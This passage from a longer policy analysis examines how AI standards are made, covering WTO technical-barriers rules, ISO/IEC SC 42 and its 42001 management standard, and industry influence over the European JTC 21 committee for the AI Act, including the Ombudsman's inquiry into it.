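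Even so, early participants have sometimes lost at ratification what they won in negotiation. In 2018 the United States, Mexico and Canada signed a trade agreement that gave makers of biologic drugs the market protection they had sought, for at least ten years. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019 and held up the agreement until the administration reopened the text. The three governments removed the protection that December, and Congress approved the agreement soon afterwards. Fast-track did not prevent this, because the House leadership could refuse to proceed.

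In July 2012, the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39. Governments had negotiated it largely in secret, with strong support from copyright owners, and people across Europe had protested against it in the streets over internet freedom.

These cases support Lall's condition, but in both the opponents were well organised and knew which provisions to stop. Clauses that draw less attention can survive ratification, as the source code rules in the same North American agreement did. International standards do not go through this stage unless a legislature takes them up later.

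### How trade law gave standards weight

Trade negotiators became interested in standards because governments could use them to keep out imports after tariffs fell. In 1979 they concluded an *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, known as the Standards Code, which bound only the governments that signed it. Under Article 2.2, signatories had to base their technical regulations and standards on international standards where these existed. A government could depart from an international standard that was inappropriate for it, for reasons such as health, safety, national security or climate, but had to explain why if another government asked.

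The Japanese ski standard of 1986 tested the Code. The committee that wrote the standard had shut foreign ski makers out of its meetings. The American and European governments began a dispute on their manufacturers' behalf, and the standard disappeared during the preliminary consultations, but by then that winter's sales season was effectively over. In this case exporters did act as a counter-lobby, because the standard kept their products out. The Code offered no comparable remedy to skiers who thought a standard was too lax.

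In 1995 the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* replaced the Code and extended these duties to every member of the new World Trade Organization. Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. Article 2.5 adds an incentive by requiring other members to presume that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows the international standard and pursues one of the agreement's listed aims, such as safety. Other members can still try to prove otherwise.

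A dispute over sardines showed how much force WTO rules could give a voluntary standard. The European Union reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while an international food standard allowed sellers to use it for related fish with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported a related species, brought a complaint, and in 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU should have based its rule on the international standard.

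The same reasoning could apply to a physical product that contains AI. A government that copied the international test would be fairly safe from a trade complaint, but one that wanted a stricter test might have to argue that the international one would not protect its citizens well enough. The people who write the international test therefore have some influence over national laws, including in countries that had no part in writing it.

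Annex 3 of the agreement contains a code of good practice for standards bodies, including private bodies that choose to accept it. A body that accepts the code must publish its work programme at least every six months, allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft and take those comments into account. It should also use international standards where suitable. Whenever possible, a single delegation should represent all of a country's interested standards bodies in an international project.

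The agreement defines an international body only as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In November 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards, and the WTO (2017) reprints them in full:

- Transparency: the body gives early notice of a project, provides drafts on request and allows time for written comments.
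- Openness: relevant bodies from all WTO members can join and take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and it tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards respond to regulatory and market needs without distorting competition or stifling innovation.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
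- Development: bodies look for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

Weiss (2016) interprets the decision to mean that the process used to develop a standard, not the name of the body, determines whether the standard is international. ASTM, the American standards organisation that published this argument, has an interest in the matter because it develops standards outside ISO and IEC. On either reading, an association that only frontier developers can join would have trouble meeting the openness principle. Companies could still adopt its documents, but governments would have little reason under WTO law to follow them.

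In Mattli and Woods's terms, the six principles improve the supply of regulation. They give outsiders notice and a right to comment, but apart from the clause on developing countries, they do little to help outsiders who can't afford to use those rights.

It is also doubtful how far these rules apply to frontier AI, because the WTO agreement covers products and excludes services, and most customers use frontier models as an online service. *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023) proposes filling the gap with a new commitment in trade agreements to base domestic AI regulation on international AI standards. The Brookings Institution published the proposal, and Google's charitable arm and IBM help fund the programme behind it. Such a commitment would make a seat on the committees that write those standards much more valuable.

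### Why European firms did better than American ones

Companies from some countries have more success in ISO and IEC than similar companies from others. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. Companies have more influence in international committees when they hear about a project early and their country takes a single position.

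European countries usually have one national standards body, with layers of committees much like ISO's. The national body passes information down to firms and combines their views into a national position. These bodies can also agree on a common European position through CEN and CENELEC before a project reaches the international level.

The United States has several hundred standards bodies, including about 300 trade associations and 130 professional societies. They compete with one another and earn part of their income from selling their standards, so they tend to share news of international projects only with their own members. No organisation above them can reliably settle their differences.

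Büthe and Mattli tested this explanation with their survey of manufacturers of chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. The European countries surveyed were Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. About 32 percent of firms responded, roughly twice the usual rate for a business survey.

| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level | 52% | 93% |
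| How often first proposals differ from the firm's practice (1 = rarely, 5 = very often) | 2.42 | 2.06 |
| Typically hear of a new standard at the preliminary stage | under 7% | over 11% |
| Know of it by the public enquiry | under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards organisation to step in | 3.1% | 16.0% |

The gap in the first proposals suggests that European firms had an advantage before the formal bargaining started. Büthe and Mattli also found that European firms were 11.5 percentage points less likely than American firms to take part rarely or never, after controlling for size, exports, the cost of switching to the new standard and previous committee experience.

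After these adjustments, a firm's size had no effect on how often it took part. Small firms may still not compete on equal terms. Large firms probably export more and have more experience on committees, so the adjustments may remove some of the advantage of being large.

Votes may also explain Europe's success, since each European country has its own vote in ISO and the United States has only one. *A Single "European Voice" in International Standardization* (2011), from the Washington research institute AICGS, discusses American views of Europe as a bloc. But extra votes would not explain why European firms learned about new projects sooner. The survey's evidence on information therefore supports Büthe and Mattli's account better than its evidence on results does.

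*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that American interests tend to prevail in private financial standard setting, such as for accounting rules, where American institutions are well coordinated and European ones are not. The size of American capital markets could explain some of this, though Büthe and Mattli reject explanations based on national economic power.

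The survey is about 25 years old and covered manufacturers, so its results are weak evidence about AI companies. It also compares firms only with other firms, so it doesn't measure consumers' influence. A well-coordinated country may get more of its industry's preferences into a standard without its consumers having any say, and Büthe and Mattli note that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards bodies.

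### Source code in digital trade agreements

Trade officials have taken up AI because different national rules can make it harder to sell across borders. The WTO's *Trading with intelligence* (2025) warns that fragmented AI regulation would especially hurt small and medium-sized businesses. According to Meltzer, some recent agreements, including one between New Zealand and the United Kingdom, commit governments to cooperate on AI standards or on recognising each other's assessments.

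Clauses on source code are more contentious. They stop a government from demanding access to a program's source code as a condition of letting a foreign company sell the program. Software companies wanted this protection because governments might pass their code to local competitors. The North American agreement extends it to algorithms expressed in source code, but lets regulators and courts demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure.

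Meltzer counts such clauses among the commitments that widen access to AI and thinks the exceptions leave governments room to regulate. The digital policy site Bot Populi argues that any ban on disclosure requirements would threaten algorithmic accountability and standards, because every sector now uses AI.

Whether a standard conflicts with these clauses depends largely on what it requires. The hypothetical test of whether a model can break into 100 practice networks could run through the developer's ordinary interface, without anyone seeing the source code. A standard that had outside inspectors examine training code before every release could conflict with the clauses if a law made it compulsory, since routine checks may not count as a specific inspection. It is also unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as source code.

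In October 2023, after lawmakers and campaign groups had pressed the administration to change course, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in the WTO's electronic commerce talks, saying it needed room to debate regulation at home. The text negotiators published in July 2024 had no such clause, which was a setback for the large technology companies, which had wanted one.

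In a traditional trade deal, exporters oppose the protected industry at home. In digital trade, the leading American exporters include the frontier developers that AI standards would regulate. Reciprocity can therefore strengthen these companies' position, because when the American government seeks better access to foreign markets, they can ask it to challenge foreign AI rules as well.

### American pressure on European digital rules

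The second Trump administration made such challenges openly. In February 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that his administration considered unfair to American companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. In November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including the AI developer Mistral.

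Lutnick's offer linked steel to digital rules, an exchange across subjects that a standards committee cannot make. It gave European steel makers, who have no direct stake in AI regulation, a reason to want looser digital rules. The counter-lobby that reciprocity creates would here have helped the American developers.

The effect on technical standards is harder to establish. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 despite American objections. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and to increase cooperation between their standards organisations, but they did not mention the AI Act's standards.

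European companies were also asking for lighter AI rules at the time, so a later concession would not by itself prove that tariffs caused it. A tariff threat does not directly pressure the private experts who draft the European standards, but it could affect the standards through the Commission, which requests them and decides whether they gain legal effect.

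## The first international AI committees, from 2017

ISO and IEC set up their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, well before large language models reached the public. Their joint information technology committee, JTC 1, proposed it at a meeting in Vladivostok. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the governing boards of ISO and IEC considered the proposal in November 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, SC 42 had already published its basic vocabulary and had been working on its best-known standard for two years.

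### From vocabulary to management

SC 42 began by defining common terms, and ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out the main concepts of AI. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, followed in December 2023. In 2025 the committee added 42005, on assessing a system's impact on people and society, and 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against 42001. Fort observed in 2024 that standards bodies had concentrated on AI in general rather than on the safety of frontier systems.

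The committee grew quickly, according to an archived ISO page, a slide deck by its chair (Diab, *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, 2023) and the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). Membership counts vary by date because countries join, leave or change status.

| Date | Participating members | Observers | Published documents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | ISO |
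| October 2023 | 37 | 23 | 20 | Diab |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |

The IEEE started earlier, in 2016, with an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. This led to standards such as IEEE 7000 (2021), a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The IEEE added a separate AI standards committee in February 2021. *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024), a guide for diplomats funded by the Australian government, reports that the committee had completed three standards and was drafting 21 by April 2024. People join the IEEE's work as paying members rather than through national delegations. Hogeveen and colleagues found that 96 percent of participants in its AI work came from industry or academia. Institutions based in the United States accounted for 37 percent and Chinese ones for 18 percent.

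### How a country reaches a position

In ISO and IEC, each national standards body forms a "mirror committee" that follows SC 42's work and decides how the country will vote. Companies, universities, government agencies and consumer groups can usually apply to join. The United States' member is the private American National Standards Institute (ANSI). An industry-led committee whose members pay annual fees prepares the American position. China's member is a government agency. Hogeveen and colleagues note that participating bodies must vote on all official decisions and base their positions on a consensus of national stakeholders.

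The national body also nominates experts to the working groups that write the texts. ISO and IEC do not pay these experts, so those without an employer's backing have to cover their own time and travel. A consultant may gain clients through the work, but a consumer group has to find the money elsewhere. Each country has one vote, but a company with offices in ten countries can put an employee on the mirror committee in each.

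The minutes of the October 2024 plenary in Versailles, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), show how new projects start. A working group recommends a project and nominates an editor, and the plenary decides whether to put it to a twelve-week ballot of all members. The plenary considered six such requests:

| Proposed project | Editor's country | Countries objecting |
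|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US |
| Removing identities from training data | India | US |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | Korea | Germany, UK |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None |
| Quality of generative AI's output data | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US |

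The United States objected to the four projects with a Chinese or Indian editor but not to the other two. The minutes don't record why, so the objections may have been about the quality of the drafts. All six requests went to a ballot anyway. SC 42's September 2025 business plan lists model description and the quality of generative AI's output among its new areas of work, so at least two of the projects appear to have gone ahead despite American and British opposition. An American has chaired the committee since it began and ANSI runs its secretariat, but neither position gave the United States a veto.

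### Countries on the record, employers off it

A working group's convenor runs its meetings and an editor controls the draft. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed 19 leadership posts in September 2025, including those in groups it shares with other committees. The United States and Ireland held four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two, while China, France, Italy, Switzerland, Australia and South Africa held one each. The Versailles meeting reappointed editors to 27 posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom held four of these each, Korea three, and the United States, China, India and Canada two each.

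These lists leave out employers, so it is impossible to tell from public records how many of SC 42's 800 or more experts work for AI developers, consultancies or universities. IEEE participants, by contrast, state their institution but not their country.

SC 42 lists Marta Janczarski as the Irish convenor of its working group on foundational standards, which is responsible for terminology and 42001. Anyone counting posts by country would record this one as Irish influence, but the acknowledgements in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) give Janczarski's job as National Standards Officer at Microsoft. Janczarski's term as convenor began in 2025, after 42001 came out, and there is no sign of anything improper.

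ISO also requires a user account to view the committee's working documents, so outsiders cannot see who proposed a clause or how the experts answered a comment. Fort points out that most of the finished standards are behind a paywall, because ISO and IEC get part of their income from selling them.

ISO lists several groups that speak for the public as liaisons to SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Liaisons can read documents and contribute to the work, but they cannot vote. In 2024 the committee named involving consumers and wider society as a challenge. In its business plan a year later, it reported as progress a project proposed by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and an initial work plan with the World Economic Forum. Neither organisation represents consumers. The business plan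 also counts more than 7,000 LinkedIn followers as an achievement, though that number suggests the public has paid the committee little attention.

In Mattli and Woods's terms, SC 42 is open to participants and has organised procedures, but its records are closed and public demand has been narrow. So they would expect its standards to suit the companies that do the work.

### Why 42001 sets no limits

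ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI but does not specify how safe any system must be. The organisation has to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies doing so.

Suppose a developer's model breaks into 60 of the 100 practice networks in the earlier example. The developer could still pass an audit if it had set its own limit at 70, documented its reasons and had the right manager approve the release. The auditor checks that the developer has a sound procedure and follows it, but the developer decides how many break-ins are too many.

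This suits developers, which keep control over their own thresholds and gain a certificate to show customers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. Some companies would also have had little to change. According to Hogeveen and colleagues, Microsoft finished the first version of an internal standard for responsible AI in 2019, the year SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard. Consultancies can charge for preparing companies for the audit, and certifiers for carrying it out. An association of certifiers became a liaison in April 2022, and six months later SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on the project that became 42006.

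But the form of 42001 has two innocent explanations. First, ISO already had management standards for quality and information security, with a common structure and matching rules for auditors, so a committee that wanted something auditors could certify had a template ready. Second, when SC 42 approved the project in October 2020, GPT-3 was only a few months old and there were no accepted tests of whether a model was dangerous, so the committee could hardly have agreed on a limit of, say, 20 break-ins that nobody could reliably count.

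ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, could have required developers to publish their test results or let outsiders test their models before release, but it requires neither. Immature science doesn't fully explain these omissions, because neither requirement depends on knowing the right threshold. It is unclear whether the committee rejected such requirements or nobody proposed them.

On this evidence, habit and weak science account for most of the standard's form, and industry benefited without having to push for it. This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires evidence that the industry intended and worked for the result. It only loosely fits the prediction that an open venue with narrow demand favours the regulated companies, because no well-organised group is known to have pushed for anything stricter. The evidence also fits Lall's argument about timing only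 loosely. The basic form of 42001 was settled two years before ChatGPT made AI a popular political issue, but there is no record of latecomers trying to change it.

### States or companies?

Many writers on AI governance treat standards as a contest between states, above all the United States and China. If they are right, anyone who explains standards by companies capturing rule makers is looking for influence in the wrong place. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) considered state power, interests, ideas and non-state actors as possible explanations for global AI rules, and found little systematic knowledge of which interests had been influential.

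China hosted SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing, and has always led its working group on computational approaches. Hogeveen and colleagues overstate the decline in China's convenor and secretariat positions in SC 42, which they report fell from five in an earlier term to one by April 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of former officers shows that three people held those five posts, and that two of the posts were in an early study group that no longer exists.

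It is much harder to show that China has succeeded, because posts and projects measure only presence, and nobody has published a comparison of Chinese proposals with SC 42's final texts. The best-documented Chinese defeat was in a different body, the UN's International Telecommunication Union, where Huawei proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocol in 2019. Two state-owned telecoms companies and a government think tank supported the proposal. The agency's secretary-general was Chinese, and Hogeveen and colleagues report that many believed he tacitly supported it too. It still failed, because other participants saw no need for it and thought it belonged in a different forum.

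China may have more influence outside the committees. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that this gives Beijing leverage over the standards used there. Wyckoff (2026) reports in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Chinese engagement may have been more performative than substantive, but is likely to earn China diplomatic credit either way.

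Chinese participants in a committee may also represent different interests. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) found in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that a variety of actors contest the country's AI policy despite the central government's influence. A proposal with a Chinese editor could come from a ministry, a company or a university.

American policy since 2025 has combined hostility to global regulation with an interest in leading on standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the task of helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and called on the government to use its position in standards bodies to counter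 authoritarian influence. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, but ISO and IEC were not among them. That April ANSI helped to run a training workshop alongside SC 42's plenary in Singapore, according to Indiplomacy (2026). ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists the United States, China and Russia as participating members at the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May.

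Some of the evidence suggests that states matter. The most significant recent proposal for testing generative AI came from Singapore, whose government agencies had spent years developing testing tools. But state power cannot easily explain why Ireland has as many leadership posts as the United States, or why American objections failed at Versailles. Even in the International Telecommunication Union, where governments are the members, many participants come from companies. Hogeveen and colleagues found that industry representatives held most of the chair and vice-chair positions in its AI focus groups. The Chinese representatives included Huawei employees, and the American ones worked for IBM, HP and John Deere.

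The two accounts mostly lead to the same predictions, because a government that wants its industry to lead will back what its companies propose. Telling them apart would require a case in which a national delegation voted against the wishes of its own leading AI companies, and the public records of SC 42 show no such case. For now, it seems most likely that governments influence which countries take part and which projects those countries support, while the wording of the standards depends more on the experts, whose employers are usually unknown.

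### The countries that are missing

Developing countries made up 33 percent of SC 42's membership in October 2023, according to Diab, and the committee's business plan gave the same share two years later. Neither document lists the countries it counts. The share may also overstate how much these countries contribute to standards, because membership takes fewer resources than sustained work on a draft.

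The leadership is less diverse. In September 2025, South Africa held one of the 19 posts, representing the partner committee in a joint group on language processing. The other posts all went to countries outside Africa and Latin America. No country from either region held any of the 27 editor posts filled by reappointment in 2024. None of the first 15 plenaries took place in Africa or Latin America, although six were online and later ones have allowed remote attendance. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries among the 25 participating members at the parent committee's 2026 meeting in Brazil.

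Hogeveen and colleagues call most countries in South and Southeast Asia and Oceania "price-takers" because they accept standards written by others. Hogeveen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of political leadership, money, trained people and large domestic AI industries. It matters more because WTO rules favour international standards.

India and Singapore show that a country's role in standards work can grow. In early 2024 Hogeveen and colleagues saw no standards body in the region pushing its own proposals, though this overlooked Japan's role. By October, Indian experts had been nominated to edit three of the six new projects at Versailles. But India and Singapore have large technology sectors or rich governments, and their progress is little help to a country that can't afford to send anyone.

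### Frontier models by late 2026

SC 42 has begun work on generative AI, though slowly. In its September 2025 plan, one working group expected to take up data management for AI agents within 12 months. Another placed a "potential AGI related topic" more than five years away (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks).

The closest thing to a frontier test is the proposed standard ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking, which compares systems on fixed sets of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Common methods would make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but would not by themselves establish which results should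 stop a developer from releasing a system.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* describes the project as an approved work item for a technical specification. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing, and they need less agreement than full standards. ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months, so counting from the Singapore meeting in April 2026, the specification would be published between late 2027 and spring 2029. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time, and until the specification is published, they can meet SC 42's main standard with tests and limits they choose themselves.

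## Access to the European committee for the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Unlike SC 42, which writes standards without knowing whether any government will use them, JTC 21 had a specific law in mind from the start. CEN and CENELEC set up this AI committee in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission expected European standards to supply much of the Act's detail.

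### What the Commission requested

Apart from a few outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps to run a power grid. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts these at an estimated 10 to 15 percent of all AI systems. The Act requires them to be accurate and open to human oversight, and any risk that remains after safety measures must be "acceptable", but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected 4 percent of qualified applicants under 40 and 7 percent of those over 55, the Act alone would not be enough to determine whether that gap was acceptable.

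On May 22, 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final Act. The Commission did not ask ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, reportedly because officials thought American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there.

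Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire, but JTC 21 also has to address fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret those rights. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the Observatory that standards tend to prescribe a process more than an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Such a standard might require the maker of the hiring tool to measure the gap between age groups and record its response, without setting a limit on the gap.

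These standards cover high-risk systems, so they affect frontier models only indirectly. General-purpose models have separate rules in the Act and their own code of practice, and the Commission did not ask JTC 21 for tests of dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. But a company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model has to meet the high-risk requirements for the tool, and may need documents and test results from the model's developer to do so. A frontier developer that sells such a tool has to meet the requirements itself. Since an amendment in 2026, the Commission's AI Office has supervised most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

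### 143 names, mostly from LinkedIn

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer when the Observatory asked for one. The group's researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. They added people whom others described as members, and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages. In January 2025 they published this count:

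| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete, and its researchers could not confirm every name. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200 and the researchers missed 57, companies and consultancies together could have made up from 39 to 68 percent of the committee. The Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more to gain from advertising a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

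In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission says the committee's March 2025 survey of its own members showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Only two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was in the majority. It gives no response rate for the survey, and an "independent" could be a self-employed consultant. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check them.

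Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of influence, because most members write nothing. An officer of one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. The companies on the list also have different interests. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, including DEKRA, which tests and certifies products and could gain business from demanding rules.

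The list is also a poor guide to frontier developers. It includes four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, but the Observatory names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The presence of large technology companies does not show whether the committee served the particular interests of frontier developers, and these standards were a side issue for most of those developers.

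### What it costs to take part

A company or charity normally joins through its national standards body, which charges a membership fee. Experts also pay for their own travel and hotels. The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be absent. According to European Commission figures, in an average year Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million, the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. These sums are for standards work on all subjects, not only AI. A Commission evaluation in 2025 found that EU money covered most of the cost of the work these groups did, but it doesn't show how much more they would have done with a larger budget.

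For some participants, time is scarcer than money. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending the meetings and combining the unions' comments was a full-time job. JTC 21 has five working groups and several dozen projects, so one full-time person could spend a day a week on each group. Newcomers also have to learn the procedure. An expert from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years.

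JTC 21 also works through national mirror committees, which gives companies with offices in several countries the same advantage as in SC 42. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same company. One anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised they all had the same line manager. Some sources said large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office.

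The few national bodies that publish their membership show a similar balance to the Observatory's count. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society made up 4 percent of the French committee and had two of the 89 members in Britain. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, without departing from it. An anonymous JTC 21 expert thought heads could still exert influence, for instance by abstaining in a way that gets others to object.

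Confidentiality makes these practices hard to check. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies taking part in the work. The code of conduct also limits what participants may say about one another. The Observatory quotes it as a general promise not to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation. The fuller text in the Commission's reply applies only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with prior consent. But the minutes are not public, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly. The source at the non-profit thought the rules prohibited even naming the committee's members.

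The four EU-funded organisations can join the working groups and comment on drafts, but only the national bodies can vote on the drafts. The same is true of the other partner and liaison organisations, of which there were 17 in all, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In a working group that decides by consensus, a well-prepared union expert may have as much influence as anyone else. But if the national bodies then disagree, the unions have to rely on whatever allies they have in each country.

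ANEC has tried to work around this. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that ANEC used a foundation grant to start a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and prepare them for their national mirror committees. In effect, ANEC is copying the multinationals' method with about one person per country.

Most of the evidence on these barriers comes from people who wanted more influence. The Observatory interviewed more than ten people but named only the committee's chair and vice-chair and three people with civil society backgrounds, none of them from a technology company. The complaints about coordinated voting are still fairly credible, since several sources described the practice and a company with offices in seven countries has an obvious reason to coordinate votes.

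### The defence of the process

CEN and CENELEC answered the criticism in a statement attached to the European Commission's reply. They pointed out that every European standard goes through a public enquiry, which all interested parties can join through the national bodies, and then normally a formal vote. For AI they had also done more than usual to inform the public. The committee had a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Hallensleben had published a dashboard of the committee's projects, which was highly unusual for a standards committee.

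The newsletter is useful. Its June 2025 issue gives the status of each draft, names the organisations that reported to the latest plenary, and describes an online workshop where the editors of the risk management standard presented its structure to selected civil society groups. But ETUC runs the newsletter, so CEN and CENELEC were citing the work of an organisation without a vote as evidence of their openness. The newsletter also opens with a warning that all ongoing projects are confidential, and refers readers to their national body for details.

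A public enquiry comes late and can cost money. The German standards body, DIN (2026), offered the draft standard on quality management for €149.80 and up during an enquiry that closed on April 20, 2026. DIN generally lets registered users read drafts online for free, so the price matters less than the timing. The experts had already been working on that text for well over a year.

The Commission defended industry's large role on the grounds that standards are highly technical and need industry's knowledge, and that companies are their main users. It added that far more civil society experts took part in JTC 21 than in the drafting of other safety standards. Some of the groups also led parts of the work. Small Business Standards led the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important subjects, and ETUC led the task group on inclusiveness.

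### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private, so the complaint was about the Commission's oversight of them. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working papers, to make consultants name their clients, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

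The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on September 26 with 13 questions, one of which concerned a Commission statement from January 2025. The Commission had said it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor such work in detail. In 2024 it ruled that the public's interest in reading finished harmonised standards, which are part of EU law, outweighs the standards bodies' interest in keeping them behind a paywall.

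In its reply of February 12, 2026, the Commission accepted more responsibility than before. It said that seven officials followed JTC 21's work as observers, and that about a dozen officials had commented on every draft in a February 2025 review. It said it would assess the final standards itself rather than hire consultants as it had for other laws. It had already told the Observatory that it would not use Ernst & Young, a firm with people on the committee.

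The Commission conceded little on transparency. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission may be right in law, but under its position the public can't see the documents that would show who changed what. People can read the standard as law only after the committee has decided its content.

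The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. This is a good argument against the conflict-of-interest rule but a weak one against publishing the experts' employers, since publication would exclude nobody. The Commission also said it did not have information on employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

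Anjinho was not satisfied on this point and asked for a meeting about how the Commission could legally require more openness, in a letter of April 30 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The inquiry ended on November 25 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of their work, and was trying to bring in more of civil society. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to be more transparent and made non-binding suggestions for doing so.

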